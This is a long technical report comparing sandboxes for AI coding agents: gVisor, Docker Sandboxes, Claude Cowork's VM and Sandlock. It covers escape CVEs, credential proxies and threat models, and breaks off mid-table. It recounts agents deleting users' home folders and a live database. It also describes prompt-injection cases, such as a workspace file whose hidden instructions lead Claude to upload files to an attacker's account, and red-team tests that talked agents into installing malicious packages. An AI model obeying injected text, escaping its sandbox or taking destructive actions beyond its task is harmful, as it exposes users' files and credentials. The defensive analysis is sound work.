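gVisor is the only product that qualifies outright on escape. To do so, a product needed no escape CVEs in the two years, plus either continuous fuzzing or a tight filter. This rule is harder on Firecracker than on gVisor. CVE-2026-5747 could at worst have let a guest take over the Firecracker process, and it counts as an escape. The equivalent in gVisor is taking over the Sentry, and gVisor's developers do not normally give such a bug a CVE number at all.

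The researchers avoid ranking the five sandboxes, but they describe gVisor's security as the strongest on five of the six measurements. Their own figures do not support this, since gVisor came fourth both for leaked details and for the number of protections that users cannot add. The study provides much better evidence for its narrower findings, particularly the outdated engines and the settings that users would want to change.

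### Adding the missing process sandboxes

The study is a preprint by two researchers who tested the sandboxes on one server, with default settings and no live exploits. It includes no Mac and no sandbox based on Landlock or Seatbelt. The researchers have published their test software, so repeating the work should be fairly easy, but neither an independent replication nor the planned second part seems to have appeared by October 2026. The second part is to examine network controls, the handling of secrets and five other aspects of each product. For a laptop agent, network controls and the handling of secrets may matter more than anything in the first part, since an injected command can leak a secret only if it can read the secret and send it out.

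Comparisons that do include process sandboxes tend to measure something else. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) present a Linux process sandbox built on Landlock and seccomp, and compare it with Docker, gVisor and Firecracker. They report that it starts in about 6 milliseconds, against roughly 300 for Docker, a useful difference for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. But their threat model excludes vulnerabilities in the host kernel, so their table has no column for kernel exposure. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which develops Sandlock. *AI Code Sandbox Security Showdown* places Codex on a scale beside the five products without measuring it.

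The existing tests would need little change to run on Linux. A researcher could run them on Codex with the network off and with it unrestricted, on Claude Code with and without its optional filter, and in a default Docker container. A run with no sandbox would provide a baseline for comparison. The results below are predictions from the documented rules.

| Measurement | Test for a process sandbox | Likely result |
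|---|---|---|
| Distinct host calls | Run strace on the sandboxed command under the same two workloads | Close to Daytona's, because the command calls the host kernel directly |
| Calls allowed | Try every call, from both 64-bit and 32-bit programs | Roughly 320 of 340 for Codex with the network off; all of them where there is no filter |
| Exploit-related functions | Run the same 14 programs inside the sandbox | Codex blocks `ptrace` and io_uring; the host kernel answers whatever remains |
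| Leaked details | Read the same 28 facts | At least as many as Daytona, since the host's own system files stay visible |
| Patch delay | Count the days from a kernel fix to the restart that loads it | Depends on the distribution and on the user |

A process sandbox can also contain outdated code. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes an agent, evidently Codex, whose code includes a copy of bubblewrap. System updates would improve the kernel's rules, but a bug in that copy would remain until OpenAI shipped a new one. The same study found that Hermes, one of the largest agents, has no operating-system sandbox of its own and relies on whichever of six environments the user selects. A researcher would therefore have to test particular products and settings rather than coding agents as a group.

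Two more tests would make the table more useful to laptop owners. The first would check whether a sandboxed command can read a planted SSH key and send it to an outside server. With their default settings, Codex and Claude Code would let the command read the key. The second would run published exploits on a deliberately outdated kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov thought such runs would mostly be trivial, which is reasonable for microVMs. But the outcome for a process sandbox can depend on a single rule, such as whether the filter blocks AF_ALG sockets, and a test would settle what the documentation leaves unclear.

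The Mac needs different tests, because strace and the 14 functions are specific to Linux. A researcher could list the drivers, system services and kernel calls that a command can reach under each agent's Seatbelt profile, then compare them with what a guest can reach through a monitor that uses Apple's hypervisor. Of the five products, Prasakis lists only microsandbox as a local microVM sandbox for the Mac. Its Linux results would not apply to the Mac, where it would run on Apple's hypervisor instead of KVM.

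## Docker Sandboxes: a virtual machine for the agent on a laptop

Docker is best known for containers, but its product for coding agents runs each agent in a microVM. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) dates the launch of Docker Sandboxes to April 2026, and OSTechNix reports that the company first showed the product in December 2025. Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026) reports that Docker's president, Mark Cavage, said in September that containers "weren't designed for the level of isolation AI agents demand". He was announcing a cloud version of the sandboxes, so he had a commercial reason to say this, though Docker also has an obvious interest in defending containers.

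### Why the agent needs its own Docker engine

The Docker engine is the background service that builds images and starts containers. Many projects need it for routine work, such as running `docker compose up` to start a database for their tests. An agent confined to a container has no engine, and the usual ways of giving it one undo the confinement.

Sharing the host engine's socket with a container gives the agent access to the host's whole disk. On a Mac, the ordinary engine runs in a Linux virtual machine, so the agent would instead get access to that machine and any Mac folders it can mount. The alternative is to run a second engine inside the container, which in practice requires Docker's privileged mode, the setting that made Daytona's containers so weak. Docker makes this its main argument against using containers for agents.

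The argument is sound for ordinary containers, though gVisor's developers are working on the same problem without a full virtual machine. It is weak for a project whose agent never starts a container. In that case, the only reason to prefer a microVM is that containers share the host's kernel.

### One session in the sandbox

When a developer runs `sbx run claude` in a project folder, Docker starts a microVM with its own Linux kernel and shares the folder with it. The folder has the same path in the guest as on the host, so the developer can find the files named in error messages. Claude Code runs in the guest under an ordinary account that can become root with `sudo`. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that the hypervisor, not the account, is the security control. The agent can therefore install system packages, but an injected command can also become root in the guest. On a Linux host,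 this was the first requirement for exploiting the 2026 KVM bugs.

When the agent runs `docker compose up`, the command goes to a private engine inside the guest. That engine downloads the database image and starts the container on the guest's kernel, without contacting the host's engine. Deleting the sandbox also deletes its images and containers.

All outgoing TCP connections, including web traffic, pass through a proxy on the host that checks each destination against a list of rules. The proxy decrypts web requests, applies the rules and re-encrypts them with a certificate that the guest trusts, according to Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), an essay by a developer in the company's programme for outside experts.

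This interception also lets Docker keep API keys out of the guest. The agent gets only a placeholder. When it calls its model provider, the proxy looks up the real key on the host and writes it into the request, according to Docker's *Credentials*. The host stores the keys in the macOS Keychain, the Windows Credential Manager or a Linux desktop's keyring. On a Linux machine without a keyring, they go into a file in the user's configuration folder, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*.

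A command that searches the whole guest should therefore find no API key, unless the developer put one there or left one in the project. SSH keys get less protection. By default, Docker gives the guest access to the host's SSH agent, a program that holds the developer's keys and signs login requests with them. An injected command cannot copy the keys, but while the sandbox is running, it can use them to log in to any server that the network rules allow. Developers can turn this access off.

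Docker leaves some other openings on purpose:

- Local tool servers that the developer registers run on the host, outside the virtual machine.
- The default network rules include broad entries such as `*.googleapis.com`, which Docker advises users to review. A rule that lets the agent download code from GitHub also lets it post the project's secrets there.
- The agent can edit the shared project directly, including files that later run on the host. In an optional clone mode, the agent edits a private copy instead, but it can still read everything in the original folder, including passwords in an `.env` file that Git ignores.

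### A stolen key without an escape

On 30 November 2026 Docker fixed CVE-2026-136998, a flaw in the proxy that guards the API keys. The flaw involved kits, packaged agent configurations that developers can get from third parties. A kit specifies which requests need a key. When a developer approves a kit, Docker records the domains that may receive the key.

From version 0.43.0, Docker kept this record but did not enforce it for third-party kits. On later runs, it checked that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub, but not where the request was going (IT之家, *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*). A malicious update to the kit could name the attacker's server as the destination, and the proxy would send the developer's real key there without asking for approval again. The log would show an ordinary permitted connection, with no sign that it had carried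 a key, according to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026).

Peyton Kennedy found the flaw and published it in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*. Endor Labs sells application security products, so it gains from the attention. Docker is more restrained in its description, which Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces. Docker gives a severity of 5.6 out of 10 and states that the developer must have approved the service earlier and then launched the modified kit. By default, Docker allows only kits from Docker Hub, its public library. The flaw affected 13 services. PCQuest reports that Kennedy demonstrated it with a test key for Anthropic, and that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

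Version 0.55.0 sends a key only to destinations the developer has approved. Anyone who ran a third-party kit on an affected version should also review those approvals and replace any key a suspicious kit could have used.

The proxy, an ordinary program on the host, failed to enforce the boundary between the kit and the developer's keys. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its rights on behalf of somebody who lacks them. The attack needed no bug in the guest kernel, the hypervisor or the virtual machine monitor, so a stronger virtual machine would not have stopped it. Keeping the keys on the host was still worthwhile, because a malicious package can steal a key stored in the guest even if the proxy has no flaw.

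Docker had published other failures of its rules earlier in the year. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), DNS lookups, which can carry small amounts of data out, bypassed the list of permitted destinations. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), the block on ICMP, the protocol behind `ping`, lapsed when Docker's background service restarted. Docker fixed both in version 0.33.0. An August entry, Lutra Security's *Docker Sandboxes read-only runtime mount writable through its shared-export alias* (2026), describes a more serious mistake that let unprivileged code in the guest write to a host folder the developer had attached as read-only. That is an escape in the sense used here, although the hypervisor worked correctly.

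### Docker's monitor and the alternatives

Firecracker runs only on Linux, so Docker wrote its own virtual machine monitor. It uses Apple's Hypervisor framework on a Mac, the Windows Hypervisor Platform on Windows and KVM on Linux. An older version, built into Docker Desktop and now deprecated, used Apple's Virtualization framework and Microsoft's Hyper-V. Apple's Virtualization framework supplies emulated devices as well as virtual processors, while its Hypervisor framework leaves the devices to the developer. On a Mac, the current product therefore relies on Apple's code to isolate the guest's memory and on Docker's code to handle its devices. Docker's code is new and closed, so outsiders have had little chance to examine it.

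Several other tools run Linux virtual machines on a Mac:

- **SideKernel** uses Apple's Virtualization framework and so far supports only Claude Code. Like Docker, it shares the current folder and uses a host proxy to keep the agent's credentials out of the guest.
- **microsandbox** starts microVMs on demand without a permanent background service, according to Glama's *Microsandbox vs. Docker*. Prasakis describes it as mainly a tool for programs that create sandboxes automatically, with a command line as an extra.
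- **Apple's `container`** runs each Linux container in a small virtual machine of its own, whereas Docker Desktop puts them all in one. It is a general tool for containers, so the developer has to install the agent and decide how to supply its keys.
- **Lima** creates general-purpose Linux virtual machines and can share Mac folders with them. It gives a developer more freedom to set up the guest, but also more to set up.

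### What the virtual machine costs

Docker has published few measurements to support its claim of "no tradeoff" between isolation and speed. It calls start-up on a laptop fast without giving a figure. The "low hundreds of milliseconds" in its September announcement refers to the cloud version, and the 125-millisecond figure is for Firecracker, a different virtual machine monitor. The essay on Docker's blog gives the start-up time as "seconds". A delay of that length hardly matters in a session of several hours, but it would matter for an agent that created dozens of sandboxes a minute.

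The essay also contains the only useful timing. Its author built the same website with Docker on the host, which took 1 minute 44.62 seconds, and in a sandbox, which took 1 minute 28.58 seconds. The author sensibly treats the sandbox's lead as noise, but one comparison cannot establish the essay's conclusion that the microVM adds "essentially zero overhead" to a build. The test also ran on a Mac with an Apple processor, where Docker's ordinary engine already runs in a virtual machine. It therefore compared two virtual machines and did not measure how much slower either is than running a build directly on macOS.

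Docker's *Architecture* says that a virtual machine with its own engine uses more resources than a container, but gives no figure for memory. Sandboxes do not share images, so three that each need a 2 GB database image use 6 GB of disk space. Docker added a disk usage report in version 0.53.0, according to its *release notes*.

Access to shared files is also slower in principle, because each request has to cross between guest and host. Docker caches reads to speed up commands that scan many files, such as `git status`, and warns against sharing a network drive or a cloud-synced folder. None of the five products that Prasakis tested notified Linux programs in the guest when a file was edited on the Mac. A web server in the guest that relies on these notifications will not reload when the developer saves a file in a Mac editor.

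Some work can't be done in a Linux guest. Prasakis says SideKernel is unsuitable for testing native Mac applications, and some macOS commands are missing. Docker documents GPU access for Linux hosts with Nvidia hardware, but not for Macs. Smaller incompatibilities can also waste time. In the essay's test, a component expected 4 KB memory pages, but the guest used 16 KB pages. The build produced a correct website but reported a failure, and the author needed 30 minutes to find out why.

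### The SideKernel survey and tests

Prasakis published his study of these obstacles in October 2026. His informal survey had 80 respondents. Of the 68 who used agents, 26 (38%) currently ran a sandbox and seven had stopped using one. These 33 current and former sandbox users reported the following problems and could choose more than one.

| Problem | Respondents, of 33 |
|---|---|
| Setting up tools, logins and settings from scratch | 8 |
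| Getting ports and networking to work | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Installing the sandbox | 5 |
| Slowness | 4 |
| Crashes | 3 |

Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty. Six of the seven who had given up said the security was not worth the effort.

Convenience was a smaller issue for the 35 people who had never used a sandbox. Only four had looked into it and found it too difficult, while 21 had never considered using one and 11 knew of no good option. Seven thought the sandbox built into their agent was enough. Prasakis counts those seven as non-users, but if they had the built-in sandbox turned on, nearly half of the agent users had some protection. However, a third of the agent users worked in security, and Prasakis expects the true share of sandbox users to be well below 38%.

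He used the main complaints to design SideKernel and to write 23 tests, each checking whether a sandbox has a particular feature. For example, SideKernel can copy Claude Code's add-ons from the Mac and save installed packages for the next session.

| Product | File sharing, of 9 | Ports and network, of 5 | Set-up, of 9 | Total, of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
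| microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis built one of the products, wrote the tests and ran them himself. To limit the bias, he fixed the criteria in advance and accepted only features that each product documents. The result still depends on the choice of tests. SideKernel alone passed three of them: pasting an image into Claude Code, copying text out, and reusing the Mac's existing login. Without those three, Docker would lead 19 to 16. Docker's documentation now describes both clipboard features, so rerunning the tests might well break the tie.

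The scores also don't measure resistance to attack, and some convenience features create risks. SideKernel automatically makes any port that a program opens in the guest available on the Mac, and Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use this to expose a harmful service. Docker lets programs in the guest write to the Mac's clipboard, and advises users who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before pasting. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. It can block all network access except to Claude's own service, but it cannot allow a chosen list of other servers.

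### An easier sandbox or a stronger one

Docker and Prasakis both argue that developers skip a sandbox that gets in their way, and use this to justify a more convenient microVM. This argument could equally justify a process sandbox, which needs no second operating system. Suppose 40 of 100 developers keep a virtual machine turned on and it stops every attack. A weaker sandbox that 80 of them keep on will protect more people as long as it stops more than half of the attacks.

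The better choice depends on the threat. A process sandbox with correct rules can stop a mistaken deletion outside the project about as well as a virtual machine can, and it is easier, so it is clearly the better choice there. It may be the worse choice against packages that carry a working kernel exploit, if those ever become common on laptops.

The larger uncertainty is whether developers would keep the weaker sandbox on more often. In the survey, 12 current users ran Docker Sandboxes and seven ran nono, a tool based on Seatbelt and Landlock. This group is too small and security-minded to settle the question, but there is no sign in these numbers that microVMs deter people. Most respondents who had never used a sandbox had never considered one, so turning on any sandbox by default would probably help them more than making an optional one slightly easier to use.

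This is an argument about what companies should ship to everybody. A developer who is willing to run a virtual machine has no reason to choose a weaker boundary just because other people won't use the stronger one. But that developer may also weaken the boundary for convenience. When a build fails, the quickest fix is often to share another folder, allow another domain or move a tool onto the host, and the hypervisor cannot protect anything the developer has opened to the guest.

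## Claude Cowork: a virtual machine with the host's files shared into it

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. It is built on the same software as Claude Code and runs Claude's commands in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. In July 2026, the company Accomplish AI reported that Anthropic had given this virtual machine access to a Mac's entire disk, although users had agreed to share only the folders they selected. Accomplish AI found that code in the virtual machine could read and change files all over the Mac, even though Apple's hypervisor worked as intended.

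### The local virtual machine

Anthropic chose a virtual machine because most Cowork users are not programmers. They cannot judge whether a shell command is safe, so asking them to approve commands would achieve little, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains. Felix Rieseberg, an Anthropic engineer who works on Cowork, wrote in a forum comment that a virtual machine also gives Claude a computer it can freely reconfigure and provides "hard guarantees at the boundary".

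When a developer connects a project folder to Cowork and asks Claude to run the project's tests, the desktop app starts a guest virtual machine using Apple's Virtualization framework. According to Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, which draws on the app's code, logs and disk image, the guest runs Ubuntu 22.04 with four processor cores and 4 GB of memory. Each session gets its own temporary account without administrator rights, and a seccomp filter limits its system calls. `coworkd`, a root service in the guest, makes the connected folder available to that account. If Claude needs another folder, the app asks the user to approve it.

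At first the whole agent ran in the guest, and Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main program to the host. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, only shell commands and the code Claude writes still run in the guest. Claude's file tools, web requests and local tool servers run on the host, where the app's own permission rules limit them. Anthropic says the move had little effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code. That argument is reasonable for a malicious package that a command installs, but the limits on Claude's own file edits now depend on the app checking every path correctly.

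Anthropic writes that the guest receives the user's workspace and a `.claude` folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". It counts six isolation mechanisms. Two work outside the guest's kernel and would still hold if an attacker became root in the guest. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic deliberately kept minimal. Pluto Security found that `coworkd` ran with its optional protections turned off, and concluded that the virtual machine was the security boundary, not anything inside it. The design is sound as long as the guest's root user cannot reach anything the Mac's owner did not mean to share.

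### One guest bug and the whole disk

According to The Hacker News, Accomplish AI found the Mac's whole file system mounted in the guest with write access, where only the guest's root user could see it. The session's account could see only the connected folders. If this is right, Anthropic's description was true for that account but not for root.

Software on the host opens files in a shared folder for the guest, with the logged-in user's rights. It can refuse requests for files outside that folder, but this has no effect if the folder is the whole disk. With the whole disk shared, only the guest's kernel kept a session's commands away from the rest of the Mac's files.

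Accomplish AI got past that kernel with CVE-2026-46331, a bug in the Linux code that edits network packets. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) explains that the kernel calculated how much data to copy before determining how much it would change, so a write could land in the shared page cache, as with Copy Fail. An attacker needs permission to administer a network, which the session's account could get by creating a user namespace.

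The guest's restrictions on network access did not prevent this. Pluto Security found that commands in the guest could not open ordinary internet connections, but according to SOCRadar, a session could still use netlink, the interface programs use to configure Linux's networking. As with Codex's filter, rules designed to control the network left a lot of kernel code reachable.

Accomplish AI tested the attack on its own Mac by connecting one folder to a new session and sending a short message. The agent then read and wrote files far outside that folder without a permission prompt. It had the logged-in user's rights on the Mac, not an administrator's, and the attack did not involve the macOS kernel. The user's rights include access to SSH keys and cloud credentials. An attacker who can change the user's shell startup file can also run commands on the Mac the next time the user opens a terminal.

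The virtual machine protected the user's files about as well as a process sandbox on Linux would have, because one bug in a Linux kernel was enough to expose them in either case. It still used disk space, memory and battery power on the user's computer.

### Anthropic's response

Accomplish AI published its findings on 23 July and estimated that they affected roughly 500,000 macOS users who ran local sessions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. The Hacker News gives the same figure without explaining how the company reached it. The figure is an estimate of how many people were at risk, and SOCRadar found no confirmed attacks. The researchers did not name the affected versions or establish whether the attack works on Windows, and SharedRoot has no CVE number of its own.

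Anthropic closed the report as "informative", a label bug-reporting programmes use for findings they do not plan to treat as vulnerabilities. The Hacker News calls the problem "patched" in one place but also says that Anthropic issued no fix and that people who run Cowork locally are still exposed. These statements seem to conflict because new versions of Cowork run the guest in Anthropic's cloud by default but still allow local sessions.

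SharedRoot was probably not the main reason for that change. MacRumors' *Claude Cowork Expands to iPhone and the Web* (2026) reported the cloud version on 7 July, more than two weeks before the disclosure, though Anthropic may already have received the report privately. In October, Rieseberg gave other reasons in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*. Users disliked that the virtual machine took up disk space, drained the battery and reduced speed, and that work stopped when they closed the laptop. He also described the old version as "mapping in just the data you explicitly added to your session". This contradicts Accomplish AI's finding, unless he meant only what the session's account could see.

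SharedRoot is an escape because code in the guest reached far more than the workspace. Anthropic had written that Cowork's design accounted for the possibility that Claude might one day misbehave, and that a compromised Claude was meant to reach only the workspace. Anthropic did not write the Linux bug, but it chose the file share that made the escape possible.

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Accomplish AI, argues that a guest like this is "structurally one bug behind, all the time", because new kernel bugs keep appearing and fixes take time to reach the guest's disk image. The record of Linux bugs in 2026 supports him. His company recommends turning off unprivileged user namespaces, which would block this bug and others like it, and sharing only the connected folders. Sharing only those folders would protect the host more, because an attacker who became root in the guest through any bug would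 still find only those host files there.

Another flaw in Cowork exposed the guest to attack from the host. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* describes versions of Claude Desktop that did not check whether anyone had altered the guest's disk image before starting it. A program already running under the user's account could add code to the image, and that code would run in every later session with access to the shared folders. Such a program could usually read those folders anyway, but the flaw let it hide code from security software on the host, which Anthropic says cannot look inside the guest.

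### How much to share

A virtual machine protects only what the developer or the product does not share with it. Hostile code in the guest can do anything to a shared folder that the share's permissions allow, so the choice of folders and permissions limits the damage.

| What the guest gets | What hostile code can read | What it can change on the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole disk, writable | Every file the user can read | Every file the user can change | None in daily use |
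| One workspace, writable | The project, including any passwords in it | The project | Keeping secrets out of the folder |
| A read-only copy | Whatever the developer copied | Nothing | The agent can give advice but cannot deliver edits |
| A private copy whose changes return as a patch | Whatever the developer copied | Nothing until the developer applies the patch | Reviewing patches and supplying missing files |

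Cowork can share a folder read-only, with write access, or with write access but no right to delete. The no-deletion mode protects against a careless clean-up command, but a program with write access can presumably still erase a file's contents.

Even a read-only share can expose sensitive files. In its documentation for companies that run Claude Desktop on other providers' platforms, Anthropic tells administrators to leave the home folder off the list of folders users may attach, because the home folder holds SSH keys and shell startup files. Claude can read every listed folder, whatever mode the administrator sets. The read-only setting applies only to Cowork, so Claude Code sessions in the same app may still be able to change a folder marked read-only.

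The software also has to determine correctly which paths are inside the shared folder. A project can contain a symbolic link, a small file that points to another location, such as the developer's credentials. Anthropic warns that a product must follow such links before it checks whether a path is permitted. Otherwise, it could allow a path that appears to be inside the folder but leads outside it.

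A copy avoids most of these problems. A copy made with `git clone` leaves out files that Git does not track, which often include the `.env` file with the project's passwords. But it includes the project's history, so a password that somebody committed and later deleted is still there. In Cowork's cloud version, the desktop app instead fetches individual files when the guest needs them, which keeps the decision about each file on the user's computer, outside the guest's kernel.

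Files in shared folders can leak over the network, even if the user chose the folders carefully. Cowork has to let the guest contact Anthropic's service, and an outside researcher showed how an attacker could exploit this. In the demonstration, a malicious file in the workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy allowed the transfer because Anthropic's service was on its list of allowed destinations.

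Anthropic fixed this with another proxy, which rejects any request to Anthropic's service without the session's own token. That proxy runs inside the guest, so an attacker with root there might be able to interfere with it.

### Changes that run on the host later

Even if a product shares only the project folder, and neither the guest's kernel nor the hypervisor has a bug, malicious code in the guest can change files that the developer later runs on the host. Suppose the agent runs `npm install` in the guest, and a malicious package's installation script changes the project's test command. When the developer later runs `npm test` in a terminal on the Mac, the changed command runs with the developer's full rights and can read the SSH key.

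Several kinds of files can cause this:

- **Build scripts** run when the developer builds or tests the project.
- **Git hooks** are commands that Git runs at set moments, such as before a commit. Git normally keeps them in its own `.git` folder, so they do not appear when the developer reviews the project's changes.
- **Editor tasks** are commands stored with a project, and some editors can run them as soon as the developer opens the folder.
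- **Dependencies** are usually in a folder that Git ignores, such as `node_modules`. A changed dependency runs when the developer starts the program, and it does not appear in a review either.

Docker Sandboxes leave the same opening by default. In a related case, Anthropic says it received three reports between mid-2025 and January 2026 of attacks on Claude Code that ran code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest attack, a developer copied a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository's `.claude/settings.json` file contained a hook. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the hook on the developer's machine before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

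Anthropic now waits for the user to agree before reading such settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet. The trust prompt helps with a stranger's repository, but it is much less useful after an agent has altered the developer's own project, because the developer has probably already marked that project as trusted.

Written instructions can come back to the host in the same way. Anthropic warns that an injected command may be saved in a mounted workspace or in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project notes that Claude Code reads at the start of each session. If the developer later starts an agent on the host without a sandbox, that agent reads the attacker's instructions and has far more access than the agent in the guest had.

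### Four countermeasures and their costs

The product can make dangerous paths read-only, even inside a writable workspace. This works for Git hooks, editor tasks and the agent's own settings, which an agent seldom needs to change, but not for build scripts and source code, which the agent has to edit. The list of paths is also easy to get wrong. Vulners' *CVE-2026-25725 Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* reports that before version 2.1.2, Claude Code's Linux sandbox did not properly protect settings.json if the file did not exist when the session started. A command in the sandbox could create the file and add a hook that would run outside the sandbox. In a virtual machine, the host's side of the share should enforce the list, because root in the guest could remove a rule that only the guest's kernel applies.

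Developers can also give the agent a separate clone of the project and bring its work back as commits or a patch. This doesn't transfer hooks in the clone's `.git` folder or altered dependencies that Git ignores. The clone takes up disk space, and the developer has to copy over any uncommitted work and untracked settings that the tests need. Git worktrees, which give one repository several working folders, are not a safe substitute because the folders normally share hooks.

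A clone does not remove malicious changes to files that Git tracks, so somebody has to read the patch before running the code. This step takes the most attention. A twenty-line change is easy to review, but updating one package can change thousands of lines in the lockfile. Developers who approve nearly every permission prompt would probably also skim a long patch late in the day. A short list of files that always need a careful look, such as build scripts and package lists, would make the review more realistic.

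The most thorough countermeasure is to run the project only in the guest. Tests, the development server and Git commands then run there, and an altered build script gains no access that the agent's commands did not already have. The developer has to forward network ports and may need an editor that can work inside the guest, because some editor extensions run project code on the host. The review is still necessary, because native Mac applications need macOS and the finished program will eventually run outside the guest, on a user's computer or a server.

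Protected paths, separate clones and reviews work about as well with a process sandbox as with a virtual machine. Codex and Claude Code already protect some paths, and a developer can make a separate clone the sandbox's only writable folder. Running builds in the same process sandbox also stops an altered script from reading the SSH key or contacting a server, provided the rules forbid both. A virtual machine is better here only if the script contains a kernel exploit.

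## The argument that a laptop agent does not need a hypervisor

If a virtual machine is better than a process sandbox only against code that carries a kernel exploit, its advantage on a laptop depends on how often an agent runs such code. Multikernel Technologies designed its process sandbox, Sandlock, for developers' machines and did not try to make it withstand kernel exploits. SCALE, a Linux conference, introduces the company's founder, Cong Wang, as a kernel developer of 17 years who has maintained one of Linux's networking subsystems since 2017.

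Multikernel, the company behind Sandlock, gains if customers decide against hypervisors, whichever of its products they choose. It's FOSS's *You Can Now Run Multiple Linux Kernels on One Machine at Once* describes another of its products, which gives each agent its own Linux kernel running directly on part of a server's hardware, with no hypervisor. Wang's *Multikernel Architecture* (2025), which proposed this separate-kernel design, lists shared kernel vulnerabilities among the weaknesses of containers, a weakness Sandlock also has.

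### The argument in steps

Wang and Zheng start with what can go wrong on a developer's machine. An agent may run an unintended `rm -rf`, read an SSH key, contact an attacker's server, or run a script that a build has just downloaded. Each of these uses file and network operations that the kernel routinely performs for legitimate programs. The host's own kernel can refuse them by enforcing a policy that names the permitted folders and servers.

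A second kernel adds protection against bugs in the first, but Wang and Zheng leave such bugs out of their threat model. They also consider containers and microVMs too much machinery for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. They still call a microVM "the right answer" when hostile customers share a machine.

The argument's weak step is excluding kernel bugs. Excluding a threat is a legitimate way to define what a product should protect against, but it is not evidence that the threat is rare, and Wang and Zheng give no figures for how often attackers use kernel exploits against developers.

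The claim that a policy can handle the other threats is much better supported. Suppose the agent runs `npm install` under Sandlock. Before `npm` starts, Sandlock installs a seccomp filter and applies Landlock rules that limit which folders `npm` can use. These exclude the home folder unless the developer opens part of it. When `npm` tries to connect to a server, the filter pauses the call and notifies a supervisor outside the sandbox. The supervisor can read the server's address, which an ordinary filter can't do because it can't follow pointers. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy against the list of permitted servers, and connects using that copy, so hostile code gains nothing by changing the original after the check.

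Wang and Zheng, who made Sandlock, ran ten checks on it, including a read and a write outside the permitted folders and a connection to an unlisted server. Sandlock enforced the policy in all ten. The checks tested ordinary forbidden requests rather than attempts to break the supervisor.

Sandlock's faster start matters mainly when an agent opens a new sandbox for every command. A developer who keeps one virtual machine open all day waits for it to start only once. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* adds that virtualization overhead is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

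### What has gone wrong so far

In December 2025 a developer asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* reports that Claude Code ran a delete command that named three project folders and then `~/`, the developer's home folder. Willison (2025) reproduced the command and Claude's own diagnosis of the mistake. According to the security company Adversa AI, the developer lost documents and saved passwords and could not recover them because the drive had already cleared the space.

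The deletion involved no attacker and no kernel exploit. A process sandbox that allowed writes only to the project folder would have saved nearly everything. It might not have saved the project, because a recursive delete continues past files it cannot remove and would eventually have reached that folder. In a virtual machine, `~/` would normally have referred to the guest's home folder, so the host's files would also have survived.

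Codex caused similar losses in July 2026. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records a report by the investor Matt Shumer that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home folder during a clean-up. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who had investigated a handful of such reports, said they most commonly involved Codex running with full access and no sandbox, when the model tried to redefine the home folder as a temporary one and deleted the real one by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI has an interest in attributing the losses to its users' settings, but if Sottiaux is right, most of these users had turned off a process sandbox that could have prevented the loss.

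Local boundaries cannot prevent some deletions. Adversa AI also lists a July 2026 case in which Claude Code, running on its own with broad access, deleted every table in a live database hosted by Supabase. An agent in a virtual machine could have done the same if it had the credentials and could connect to the database.

The best evidence on injected commands and malicious packages comes from tests. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* summarizes six months of work on AI agents by the company's red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. In one kind of test, the team persuaded agents to install a malicious package from a Git address, and the package's code ran during installation. In another, the team gradually talked agents into revealing credentials.

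When an agent proved exploitable, the team typically found one or more of the same four weaknesses:

- Anyone on the internal network could use the agent.
- The agent's tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted its network connections.
- It could read secrets in plain text.

None of these is a kernel bug. A process sandbox with a strict policy would have stopped the malicious package from accessing the home folder or contacting unlisted servers.

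But these were authorized tests, mostly of agents that people reach through a company's chat system, so they can't show how often criminals attack agents on laptops. The testers also had no reason to try a kernel exploit when simply asking the agent worked. The incidents are biased toward visible damage, because a developer notices a missing home folder within minutes, but a package that uses a kernel exploit to copy a token may never be noticed or listed.

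SharedRoot, which researchers demonstrated on their own Mac, is the clearest example of a kernel exploit against a laptop agent. It complicates both sides' arguments because the agent was already in a virtual machine. The exploit mattered because the product had shared the whole disk with that virtual machine.

### One policy behind four boundaries

Products differ in their rules as well as their boundaries, so to compare the boundaries alone, the table below applies the same policy to all three sandboxes. The agent can read and change one project folder but cannot see the rest of the home folder. It can connect only to its model provider and a package registry, and it holds no credentials. The host kernel in the fourth row lacks the relevant fix. The entries follow from how each boundary works, not from a test.

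| Threat | No sandbox | Process sandbox | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
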